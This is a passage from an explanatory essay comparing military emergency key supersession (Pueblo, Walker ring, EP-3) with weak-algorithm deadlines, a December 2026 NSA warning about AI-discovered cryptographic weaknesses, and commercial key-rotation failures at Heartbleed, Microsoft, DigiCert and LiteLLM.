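Emergency supersession would have failed too, because a new edition would have arrived in the same safe as the old one. Smith (1997) points out in *Ultra and the Walker Case* that Walker and his friend Jerry Whitworth, who both worked inside naval communications, would have passed any change straight on to the Soviets. Whitworth kept supplying keys after Walker retired in 1976, until his own retirement in 1984.

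NSA had warnings that keys could be compromised. It learned that in the late 1960s the KGB had set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks, with twenty agents working on North Americans alone. A study under David Boak, the head of communications security, concluded that keys were highly vulnerable to compromise. NSA also worried about codebreaking, because it found that the Navy was sending about six times as much traffic over its KW-7 and KW-37 circuits as the machines could safely handle. Its technicians began designing a circuit board to protect the KW-7 at those volumes, which might have prevented codebreaking but would not have protected traffic from someone with a copy of the key.

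A controlling authority could not tell from any of this which edition to replace. The incident rules apply to a particular canister or segment, so an evaluator cannot assess a general suspicion that someone is selling keys.

Smith, a Navy captain, reports that Soviet intelligence ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable logistics. From the early 1970s Rich Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, sometimes wondered whether the Soviets were reading the Navy's messages, but he had no proof. Smith thinks the Soviets probably took similar care to the British, who hid their reading of German naval messages in the Second World War by arranging a plausible cover story for each operation based on it. Replacing the Navy's systems worldwide would have been enormously expensive, so nobody would do it on suspicion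 alone.

Walker was discovered because his former wife Barbara told the FBI in November 1984 that he was a spy, not because of anything to do with the keys. The FBI did nothing at first, but agents in Norfolk later took her seriously, tapped his telephone and arrested him on 20 May 1985. By then Whitworth had retired, so the ring's last keys had probably expired and there may have been little left to supersede.

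### How much did the Soviets read?

A month after the arrests, Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's senior officer, said the Navy had the problem "bounded". In July 1985 Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB defector, said the KGB had used Walker's material to decipher over a million messages. Smith thinks the Soviets could have read far more than that.

The *Pueblo* figures give a rough check on Smith's claim. Excluding the KW-7, the November 1967 keys aboard that ship covered about 103,000 messages. At that rate, a million messages is about ten months of traffic, and the ring operated for about seventeen years. Walker's holdings and traffic volumes varied, but Smith is very likely right about what was available.

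How much the Soviets actually read is uncertain. Yurchenko spoke of thousands of people working on the material. In 1994 a Russian source who said he had led the work put the staff at 25 and described the daily output as low. NSA never confirmed the figure of a million decrypted messages and thought it possible that the Soviets had exploited only a fraction of the material. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on staffing but less so on output, since 25 people working for seventeen years would have needed to decrypt only about nine messages each per working day to reach a million.

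Many of those messages were probably months old when the Soviets read them. According to Smith, their tactical value was usually questionable, and the worst damage probably came from what the Soviet navy learned from them about its own weaknesses and the next generation of American weapons. The slow delivery may have reduced the harm in peacetime. In a war, Walker or Whitworth could have sent future keys, and the Soviets might have read orders as the Navy gave them.

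The reforms after the Walker case aimed more at preventing the copying of keys than at speeding up the response to a compromise. In 1988 the government decided to emphasise two-person control of keys. NSA sped up its work on electronic keys and its replacement of older machines with the KG-84, which could use those keys. It also pressed the Navy to send less traffic over each net. Two-person control fails if both people take part in the theft, and Walker recruited a friend, a brother and a son.

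### The EP-3, 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an EP-3 about 70 nautical miles southeast of Hainan Island. The American crew landed at Lingshui airfield 29 minutes later. The Navy and NSA appointed a team to assess the losses, and The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) made the team's report public.

According to NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, the aircraft carried nearly a month of keys and codebook pages that were not due to take effect until well after its scheduled landing. The squadron owned electronic loaders that could have held the keys and erased them in moments, but the crew had left the loaders behind and brought paper keys.

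After the collision, the EP-3's crew threw a box of canisters and codebooks into the sea, along with three of their four key-loading devices. An estimated 95 percent or so of the keys and codebooks went overboard, and sixteen remained. The crew tore up the remaining paper by hand and scattered it around the cabin, but American experts were able to piece together tape torn this way. When China returned the aircraft, some of the torn key was missing.

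The crew erased the keys from all sixteen encryption devices still aboard but did not destroy the devices. They waited to erase the key for the satellite radio. Emergency destruction had cut the radio's power and wiped its frequencies, but a crew member retuned it from memory. Because its encryption device still held a key, the crew could report by secure voice, seven minutes after landing, that they were on the ground at Lingshui. They then erased that key.

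NSA still had to find out which keys were aboard. An accurate inventory was hard to get quickly, so NSA staff contacted representatives in Okinawa, where the flight had started. The same day, they told the controlling authorities to supersede all the affected keys. They sent some replacements over the air and checked that the rest were available in the Pacific or that NSA could make them quickly. Within 15 hours of the landing, every key except one had been superseded.

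The exception was the worldwide GPS key, which military receivers use to check that a signal is genuine. U.S. Space Command replaced it by 12 April, eleven days after the landing. About 250,000 users held the key, including some foreign partners, and this was its first global supersession. It helped that Space Command had learned from operations in Europe to place later editions with users in advance.

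In the meantime China might have used the key to send false GPS signals, but the team found no anomalies during those days. Like the identification key, a GPS key has little value to an impostor once it expires, so this exposure ended with the supersession.

The risk was to encrypted messages that had already been sent. The flight had taken off at 1947 GMT on 31 March, so it needed keys for two days. If China recorded the Pacific traffic and reconstructed the torn tape, it could read messages from 31 March and 1 April on the affected nets. The controlling authorities reported that traffic had been light because it was a weekend, and that most of it was tactical reports that were soon out of date.

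If the nets changed key at midnight GMT, replacing the 1 April keys after 15 hours protected only about seven hours of that day's traffic. Cancelling any later keys that had survived in the cabin was the greater benefit. The Americans could not be certain which ones had survived.

The team rated the damage to American encryption as low, meaning the United States could recover with normal effort. It rated the loss of tactical intelligence methods as medium. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of intelligence, told The Intercept that the collision may not have been a "seismic event" for intelligence losses, though it mattered in relations with China.

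### What the cases have in common

| | *Pueblo* | Walker ring | EP-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the authorities learned | Attack on the ship | Tip from Walker's former wife | Crew's own radio report |
| Time from loss to order | 1 day | No order while the ring was active | Same day |
| Slowest replacement | 38 days, for reserve key and tactical codes | None known | 11 days, for GPS |
| Traffic exposed | 1 November 1967 to 24 January 1968 | Parts of about 17 years | 31 March and 1 April 2001 |

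Supersession worked well when the loss was obvious, and it had improved by 2001. But an emergency order can replace only the keys that somebody thinks are missing, and even an obvious loss can include keys that nobody has missed. The United States knew that North Korea had the *Pueblo*, but it took eleven months to learn that North Korea also had the November keys.

Both crews also had too much key aboard. NSA concluded that if the *Pueblo* had carried only authorised material and its crew had practised destroying it, the damage to American cryptography would have been negligible. Thirty-three years later, the team that investigated the EP-3 loss recommended taking only the key each mission needed, keeping a ready inventory, and leaving paper tape at the base. It also found that the crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive into the sea, and blamed poor training for their failure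 to do so.

The low ratings deserve some caution because NSA helped judge machines it had designed. Smith thinks NSA may have had an institutional bias against believing that anyone was exploiting its systems, as German naval intelligence did when it investigated its own ciphers. In the EP-3 case, the team at least assumed that China would exploit everything it captured, and checked the exposed traffic with the people who had sent it.

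The rating of the EP-3 loss still depends on Tordella's condition that the enemy has no other source of keys. Every type of encryption device left on the aircraft had been compromised before, and parts of the KG-84 had appeared on internet auction sites. The team also found strong evidence that China had aggressively sought such equipment. These devices would not help China read current messages without the keys, but an inventory of one aircraft could not show whether someone elsewhere was selling them.

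## When the algorithm is weak: cease-key dates and the December 2026 warning

The Soviet Union needed John Walker to supply the U.S. Navy's keys because it could not work them out itself. If the mathematics behind a key is weak, an enemy who has recorded the traffic can calculate the key without stealing it. Emergency supersession doesn't help, because the enemy can calculate the new key in the same way. The net has to change its algorithm, and often its equipment too.

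For years planners worried about weak algorithms mainly because of quantum computers, which could one day solve the problems that today's public-key methods depend on. In December 2026 NSA gave a second reason to worry, saying that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography already in use.

### Why a fresh key doesn't help

Diffie–Hellman key agreement is safe only as long as nobody can recover the secret a from g^a mod p. With the toy values p = 23 and g = 5, headquarters picks a = 3 and sends 5³ mod 23 = 10. The ship picks b = 7 and sends 5⁷ mod 23 = 17. Both sides then calculate the shared value, 14.

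An eavesdropper sees the 10 and the 17 and tries the powers of 5 mod 23 in turn, getting 5, 2 and 10. The third matches the 10, so a is 3, and 17³ mod 23 gives 14. If the stations change key, they pick a new a and b, and the eavesdropper repeats the search.

If p is 2,048 bits long, trying the powers in turn would take far longer than the age of the universe. Many newer systems use points on an elliptic curve instead, which gives similar protection with shorter numbers. The best published general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. A mathematical shortcut that cut this to, say, 2^70 steps would probably let a large government recover the keys.

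Forward secrecy fails here as well. Even if both sides erase a and b after each connection, g^a and g^b crossed the link in the open, so anyone who recorded them and can reverse the calculation can recover the session key.

Frequent key changes still have some value while an attack is expensive. If breaking one key exchange costs a million dollars, reading a full day of traffic costs the attacker a million dollars when the link uses a new key exchange every day, and 24 million when it uses a new one every hour. But the attacker can choose to break only the hours that matter, and attacks tend to get cheaper. In some attacks, most of the work also carries over from one key to the next, so extra keys add little to the attacker's cost.

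### Traffic already on tape

A stolen key can expose only the traffic from its cryptoperiod, but a weak algorithm exposes traffic from the oldest recording anyone kept to the day the last station stops using the algorithm.

How much this matters depends on how long the messages need to stay secret. Suppose they must stay secret for X years, the net will take Y years to change algorithm, and an enemy will be able to break the old one in Z years. The last message under the old algorithm goes out in year Y and is sensitive until year X + Y, so the net loses live secrets whenever

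X + Y > Z

If X is 10, Y is 5 and Z is 12, the enemy can read messages sent in years 2 to 5 while they are still sensitive. The net could prevent this by finishing its migration in two years. If Z is 1, the enemy can also read sensitive messages from the past nine years, and no migration can protect those.

A forger who breaks a digital signature algorithm gains nothing from old recordings, but can impersonate a station to any device that still accepts the algorithm. Replacing the algorithm ends this danger only when the last device stops accepting the old one. Similarly, the compromised key list cannot protect a telephone that has not received it.

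### Keys delivered in advance

The older practice of delivering keys by courier resists quantum attacks well. Five stations that load the same segment from a paper tape never exchange public values such as g^a, so an eavesdropper has no public-key calculation to reverse and would have to attack the cipher itself. Even a quantum computer would need roughly 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit symmetric key by the best known general method.

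The protection depends on how the key arrived. Navy accounts also receive electronic keys from NSA's central facility through the FIREFLY protocol. An enemy who recorded such a delivery and could break the protocol might recover every traffic key in it and then read the traffic, even though the traffic cipher was sound. NSA has not said whether the new weaknesses affect FIREFLY.

In radio rekeying, the same condition applies to the key-encryption key. A new traffic key sent under a symmetric key-encryption key is safe from this kind of attack if the key-encryption key came on tape, but it may not be if two devices agreed on that key by a public-key method.

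The Pentagon is moving away from keys shared in advance, even though they resist codebreaking. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, a defence memo sets deadlines for phasing out pre-shared keys and protocols based on symmetric keys. It also bars the department's components from buying or testing commercial quantum-resistant products that use them. The memo seems to concern commercial products more than the keys NSA makes. The likely reason for the phase-out is that shared keys are hard to manage, since burglars or dishonest clerks can steal them and a large network needs a great many.

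### Cease-key dates

On classified networks, a cease-key date is the counterpart of supersession for a whole algorithm. Stations may not use the algorithm's keys after that date. Under Article 945 of the Navy's EKMS-1E, using them past the date without approval is a cryptographic incident that the command must report. The article cites CJCSI 6510.02, an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

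A crew can therefore cause an incident by using a genuine, unexpired key that has been locked in the safe since it arrived. The rule is sensible because operators cannot tell whether an algorithm is still strong, and the equipment works as well the day after the cease-key date as it did the day before.

A cease-key date also takes far longer to put into effect than an emergency supersession. A controlling authority can replace one net's key from reserve editions, but these don't help if the equipment cannot run the new algorithm. Every net that uses the old algorithm has to change, and some need new hardware. The date therefore has to be set years ahead, and some units will ask to go past it.

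Granting an exception that extends the life of a weak algorithm adds to an archive that an enemy may already be able to read, whereas a longer cryptoperiod puts a few more days of traffic under a key that is probably safe. Refusing the exception may still be worse if the unit's only alternative is to talk without encryption.

### The timetable before the warning

The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) is NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, which are mainly classified and military networks. Its main public-key algorithms are ML-KEM, for establishing shared keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both are NIST standards based on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers expect to be hard for quantum computers to solve.

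NSA (2026) restated the main dates on 1 October, citing a policy of the Committee on National Security Systems. The Department of War (DoW, formerly the Defense Department) sets another date in its post-quantum strategy.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | New commercial national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms |
| By 31 December 2030 | Systems that cannot support them must be phased out |
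| By 31 December 2031 | All of the department's systems must use them, unless it notes an exception |

Under these dates, a system bought in January 2027 could support ML-KEM but keep using an older key-agreement method for almost five years, and an enemy could record its traffic throughout that time.

Civilian agencies follow a separate track. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks", to speed up the national move to post-quantum cryptography. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), also known as M-26-15, gives agencies instructions for the migration and builds on a 2022 statute about preparing them for quantum computing.

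### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December, NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their transition immediately. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. It named neither the companies nor the algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) described 1 January, 30 days after the warning, as a CNSA 2.0 deadline.

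NSA asked owners to list everywhere they rely on public-key algorithms, signatures and firmware checks, assess the risk, and act on the most urgent cases. It singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys a device uses to check its own software), which may be impossible to update after purchase.

In a joint statement the same day, the Office of the National Cyber Director, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They called this their current assessment, made in consultation with the companies. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reported that eight technology companies, among them Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call that day.

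Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement, the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now but have brought the planned date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

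If the companies finish on 30 June 2027, they will have taken 210 days from NSA's warning. U.S. forces replaced the *Pueblo*'s reserve keys in 38 days, and the GPS key within 11 days of the EP-3's landing. The companies are probably moving quickly for a change of algorithm, but traffic that still depends on the weak methods can be recorded in the meantime.

The companies say the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to the four papers on lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November. One of those papers describes how a quantum computer could attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the other three support the security of lattice methods.

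NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but urged organisations to migrate faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks the assessment refers to the published lattice papers, which would mean NIST has not publicly assessed the withheld findings.

### Which algorithms are weak?

The government and the companies have not named the affected algorithms. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and nobody has published what resources an attack would require. The companies' statement does not make clear whether the two teams found the same weakness.

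*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) gives the most detailed public guess. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, thinks 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. These include P-256 and Curve25519, which secure most web connections that do not yet use post-quantum methods. In its technical advisory, NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but does not list RSA, the other widely used public-key method. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the government reported no quantum computing breakthrough.

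Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds the list less convincing. NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so a new advisory would include the same choices whether or not anyone had found an attack.

Hurst is right that the list proves little. A footnote in the advisory, where NSA accepts 2,048-bit RSA if old equipment requires it, is somewhat better evidence. P-256 is stronger by the usual estimates, so it is surprising that NSA does not offer it as a fallback too. NSA also now allows hybrid key exchange, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM so that an attacker must break both. Valsorda says this goes against all its previous recommendations, and sees it as a sign of haste.

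Other evidence supports this. According to Soghoian, the security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken, in the sense that cryptographers use the word. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, understands there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system, though nobody has shared the discovery with Mozilla. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, which amounts to a commercial cease-key date, though Google did not mention the discoveries when it announced the change. The most likely explanation is that 256-bit curves are weak, but RSA may be affected too, and Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, has advised people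 to assume that it is.

### Warning people without naming the problem

In its advisory, NSA warns users of a danger before replacements are ready, as a controlling authority does in a hazardous condition notice. But a controlling authority also names the edition and segments in doubt, so stations know which key to avoid. NSA's advisory does not include such details. Owners of classified systems may have received them privately, but other organisations have to infer them.

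There is a good case for secrecy, because naming the algorithm and the attack method would help other governments and criminals reproduce the attack while most systems are still vulnerable. But naming only the algorithm would give away less, and after Valsorda's post any competent adversary already has a good idea where to look. Soghoian worries that vague warnings will push organisations into a rushed migration that takes important systems down. An owner who knew which algorithm had failed could replace that one first.

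The official reassurance also has limits. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" may mean that an attack is possible but costs too much for most organisations. That would do little to reassure the owners of classified networks, whose likely eavesdroppers are governments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said there was no immediate threat but called the discovery new and valid. "New" presumably means new to the people he had heard from, since a government that had found the flaw earlier would have kept it secret.

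NSA has since told AI laboratories to stop AI-enabled encryption research while it considers tighter restrictions, according to Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026). The options include security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post).

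OpenAI and Anthropic argue that testing their models gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Halting the tests would lower the risk that a new attack leaks from a company. It would also stop two teams that have just shown they are good at finding weaknesses, at a time when many organisations may be about to fall back on RSA and P-384. Defenders would want to know whether either is weak too before they finish moving to it.

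## Emergency key replacement at commercial companies

After the warning of December 2026, thousands of organisations have to replace keys and certificates quickly. Companies call replacing keys "key rotation", whether scheduled or in an emergency. The best-documented emergency rotations of the past twelve years went badly.

Much of the evidence concerns web certificates. A website has a secret private key and a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to the site's domain name. Browsers accept the site if the authority's signature is genuine and the certificate has not expired. If someone steals the private key, the owner has to generate a new key, get a certificate for it and ask the authority to revoke the old certificate. Without revocation, the thief can pose as the site until the old certificate expires. Revocation serves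 roughly the same purpose as the compromised key list for modern military key.

### Heartbleed, 2014

On 7 April 2014 the OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts the connections of many websites, published a fix for a bug called Heartbleed. The bug was in a feature that checks whether a connection is still alive. A computer sends a short message and states its length, and the server sends the message back. Servers with the bug didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim it was 65,535 bytes long, and get back that byte and about 64 kilobytes of adjacent server memory. After enough attempts, the reply might include the server's private key. OpenSSL did not log these messages, so server owners could not tell whether anyone had tried.

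In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues treated Heartbleed as a natural experiment because it gave every owner of a vulnerable server the same reason to replace a key on the same day. They used roughly weekly internet scans from October 2013 to April 2014 and kept the 628,692 valid certificates belonging to the million most popular websites. On 6 May they downloaded the certificate authorities' revocation lists.

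By the last scan most owners had fixed the bug, so the researchers needed a way to recognise servers that used to have it. They looked for a combination of features that, among common server software, pointed to OpenSSL with heartbeat switched on. This test picked out 98 percent of the servers that another team had confirmed as vulnerable on 9 April. That comparison does not measure how many servers the test wrongly counted that had never been vulnerable, such as those upgraded from a much older version straight to the fixed one, but the researchers suspected there were few.

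They found 107,712 certificates whose keys could have leaked. By 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, owners had replaced 26.7 percent of them and revoked fewer than 13 percent.

About 4 percent of the certificates that owners reissued because of Heartbleed used the same private key as before, so replacing them achieved nothing. Netcraft made a wider count in *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* and found more than 30,000 certificates that owners had revoked and reissued without changing the key. Zhang and colleagues also found that owners did not revoke the old certificate in 60 percent of the replacements they made because of Heartbleed. A fifth of those old certificates had at least two years left before they expired.

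People caused most of the delays. About 95 percent of certificate authorities had updated their revocation lists within the previous day, so they could have revoked certificates much faster than they did. The number of websites revoking certificates fell every weekend, including the first one after the announcement.

Most of these keys probably never leaked. Another research team searched old recordings of network traffic and found no sign that anyone had used the bug before 7 April. Revocation also protected users less than it should have, because many browsers did not check revocation lists. But once the bug was public anyone could use it, and an owner who could not tell whether a key had leaked was in the same position as a crew with a missing canister, a case in which the Navy presumes a compromise. Most website owners acted as if their keys were safe, perhaps without ever deciding to.

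### Microsoft's signing key, 2023

When someone logs in to a Microsoft online mailbox, the company's servers issue a token, a signed statement of who the user is. The mail system accepts any token with a valid signature, so anyone who steals the signing key can log in as other people. In May 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, broke into mailboxes this way using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

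The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account. The board was a panel of officials and industry experts that the U.S. government set up to study major breaches. The intruders used a Microsoft key that should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government and company mailboxes too. They got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the U.S. ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

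Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. Its system for company accounts replaced signing keys automatically, but staff changed the consumer keys by hand, and not often. After a manual change contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped changing the consumer keys altogether. It had no alerts for the age of active keys. The key was therefore still valid when the intruders used it, 26 months after its planned retirement.

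Microsoft's engineers, like the troops who left NESTOR switched off in Vietnam, had a security measure that interfered with their work. People avoid changing keys when it interrupts service. Pausing key changes for a few weeks after an outage is defensible, but Microsoft's pause left no limit on how long the key could stay in use.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June its security staff saw odd access to its mail, and the next day they got alerts from their own detection rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule relied on a detailed access log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Earlier alerts had been false alarms, but the staff investigated these and called Microsoft the same day. Few other victims had the log, and Microsoft could not supply past records to those without the licence. The Commerce Department learned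 of its own breach from Microsoft on 23 June, 17 days after the intruders first got in.

At first Microsoft assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised devices. In the Board's chronology, Microsoft withdrew the key on 24 June but did not discover that the intruders were using it until about 26 June. One of these dates is probably wrong, unless Microsoft withdrew the key before it understood the attack. Either way, Microsoft withdrew the key 8 to 11 days after the State Department's call. After that, any token signed with the key had to be a forgery, which helped Microsoft trace the victims.

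Microsoft never established how or when the intruders got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack using a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, which the intruders could have reached through an engineer's account they had compromised in 2021. Microsoft soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, and told the Board in November. It did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

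Because the theft was unexplained, Microsoft could not rule out that the intruders had taken other keys in the same way, so it sensibly replaced its other signing keys as well. A controlling authority with a missing canister, by contrast, can look up which editions the canister held.

Theft of a signing key is less serious than theft of a traffic key in one respect, because a signing key doesn't decrypt recorded traffic. But an intruder who uses it to get into a mailbox for one day can copy years of stored correspondence. Withdrawing the key quickly protects mail that has not yet arrived and accounts that the intruder has not yet opened.

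### DigiCert's 24 hours, 2024

DigiCert, a large certificate authority, had to replace tens of thousands of certificates in July 2024 although nobody had stolen anything. Before issuing a certificate, DigiCert checks that the customer controls the domain name. Customers can show this by adding a random code to the domain's public records, and one form of this method requires an underscore before the code so that it can never match a real web address. Since about 2019, DigiCert's software had sometimes failed to add or check for the underscore. The odds of a code matching a real address were still negligible, because each code contained at least 150 random bits.

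Under the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on standards, DigiCert had 24 hours to revoke every certificate that depended on a faulty check. The same limit applies when an authority gets evidence that someone has stolen a certificate's private key. DigiCert (2024) told customers in a notice that "No extensions or delays are permitted."

DigiCert's revocation covered 83,267 web certificates belonging to about 6,800 customers, according to the company's own count and SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*. DigiCert later published a timeline of the delay on Mozilla's public bug tracker (Rowley 2024, *DigiCert*).

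| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert publishes a first report of the fault |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It notifies customers, and counts its 24 hours from here |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer, Alegeus Technologies, has asked a court to block the revocation |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court grants a temporary restraining order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert postpones all the revocations by up to 120 hours |
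| 3 August, 19:30 | Final deadline for web certificates |

DigiCert revoked the last of the web certificates on 3 August. The 1,308 email certificates with the same fault took until 9 August.

DigiCert spent the first 20 hours identifying which certificates to revoke, partly because the only team with access to the necessary database was not readily available. It did not count those hours toward its deadline. The Navy's rules have a similar gap, since a controlling authority's time limit for judging an incident starts only when it has enough information.

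Many customers had no chance of meeting the deadline. Some mistook the email for phishing and others never saw it. DigiCert wrote on its status page that some operators of critical infrastructure could not install all their new certificates in time without interrupting important services. DigiCert had not planned to grant extensions, so it had no process for judging requests. After it made an exception for one customer, so many others claimed exceptional circumstances that the reviewers could not keep up. DigiCert then extended the deadline to 3 August for all customers who had not yet finished.

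DigiCert's revocation of the certificates did little damage at the deadline. *Third Parties and Certificate Revocations* (Calvano, 2024) tracked the certificates of outside services that websites load into their pages and found that about 8 percent had not been updated by the end of the count. The revocation affected only two major services, a security tool on about 14,000 sites and a live-chat system on about 200, and the sites themselves kept working. This suggests that some of the customers' warnings were exaggerated, though the extra four days probably prevented many failures.

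Five days was a reasonable time to replace certificates with a technical fault and a negligible risk. But if thieves had taken the 83,267 private keys, the same customers would have been just as slow to replace them, and the thieves could have impersonated their websites in the meantime.

### LiteLLM's forgotten key, 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets software send requests to many AI models. On 27 May 2026, someone at the project published a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to a system that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. Staff quickly spotted the mistake, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. Jensen and Wang (2026) wrote in their root-cause report, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, that "key revocation did not occur for the master key."

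The rest of the sequence appears in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), which draws on their report:

1. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the agent system and took a GitHub access token from it. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave control of every repository.
2. The same day, the attacker used that control to steal the tokens of two engineers.
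3. On 21 October the attacker pointed LiteLLM's release system at a lookalike repository, started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.
4. The malicious version went out at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI, the main public library of Python software, blocked it at 13:23.

LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. It had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to publish more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release between them. A thief with two engineers' credentials could therefore publish a release alone.

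Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version by people and automated systems in those two hours. The malware stole passwords and keys from the computers it reached. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use. The number of victims is unclear because one organisation's systems can download a package many times, and no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October.

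LiteLLM told anyone who had installed that version on an internet-connected computer to change every password and key the computer could reach. The advice came too late for some of them. A victim who took 24 hours to report the loss, as the Navy allows for key in force, would have given the attacker most of a day with working credentials.

LiteLLM's staff made the right judgement in May but failed to act on it. Removing the file meant fewer people would find the key, but anyone who had already copied it could still use it. Because the key still worked, nothing reminded the staff to act. On a military radio net that shares one key, a station that misses a key change usually finds out at once, because it can't talk to the others. The only way to check that a company has revoked a key like LiteLLM's is to try the old key.

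LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* describes a plan, made after a compromise in March, to replace stored release credentials with short-lived ones. LiteLLM had begun to do this, but it probably couldn't have stopped the October attack, because the attacker controlled the system that requests the credentials. LiteLLM replaced the key that signs its container images on 23 October, and since November it has signed releases without a stored key, which leaves one fewer key to steal. This would not stop an attacker who controls the release system, as in October, when the malicious version came out of LiteLLM's own system with a signature.

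### Automatic renewal and shorter lifetimes

DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on the fact that most affected customers still requested and installed certificates by hand. Several commenters on the bug tracker instead blamed DigiCert for being willing to delay, warning customers in advance and gathering its data slowly. The ACME protocol avoids the manual work by letting a server request a certificate from a certificate authority, prove that it controls the domain and install the certificate.

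Some customers who used automation also missed the 24-hour deadline. An ordinary ACME program renews a certificate when it is close to expiry and cannot detect that the authority is about to revoke it. An extension called ACME Renewal Information (ARI) fixes this by letting the authority publish a suggested renewal time, which the program checks regularly. DigiCert did not support ARI in July 2024, and adding it was the only corrective action the company offered. Its report first gave a due date of 19 January 2038, which DigiCert corrected to December 2024 after a reader complained. Google's Chrome team supported ARI but pointed out that few authorities or customers had adopted it.

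In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of web certificates in steps, making manual renewal impractical.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time left to a thief if nobody revokes | Renewals per day for a company with 1,000 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 2.5 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 5 |
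| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 10 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days | 21 |

The third column assumes that a theft is equally likely at any point in the certificate's life. A company that renews early, as most do, will need more renewals than the last column shows.

Shorter lifetimes also reduce how long faulty certificates stay in use. From 2029, an authority may rely on a domain check for only 10 days before repeating it. DigiCert accidentally fixed its missing underscore on 11 June 2024, seven weeks before it understood the fault. Under the 2029 limits, most of the faulty certificates would have expired before anyone had to revoke them.

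Certificates that last about a week or less are exempt from the revocation rules. Like a daily key segment, they expire about as fast as anyone could withdraw them.

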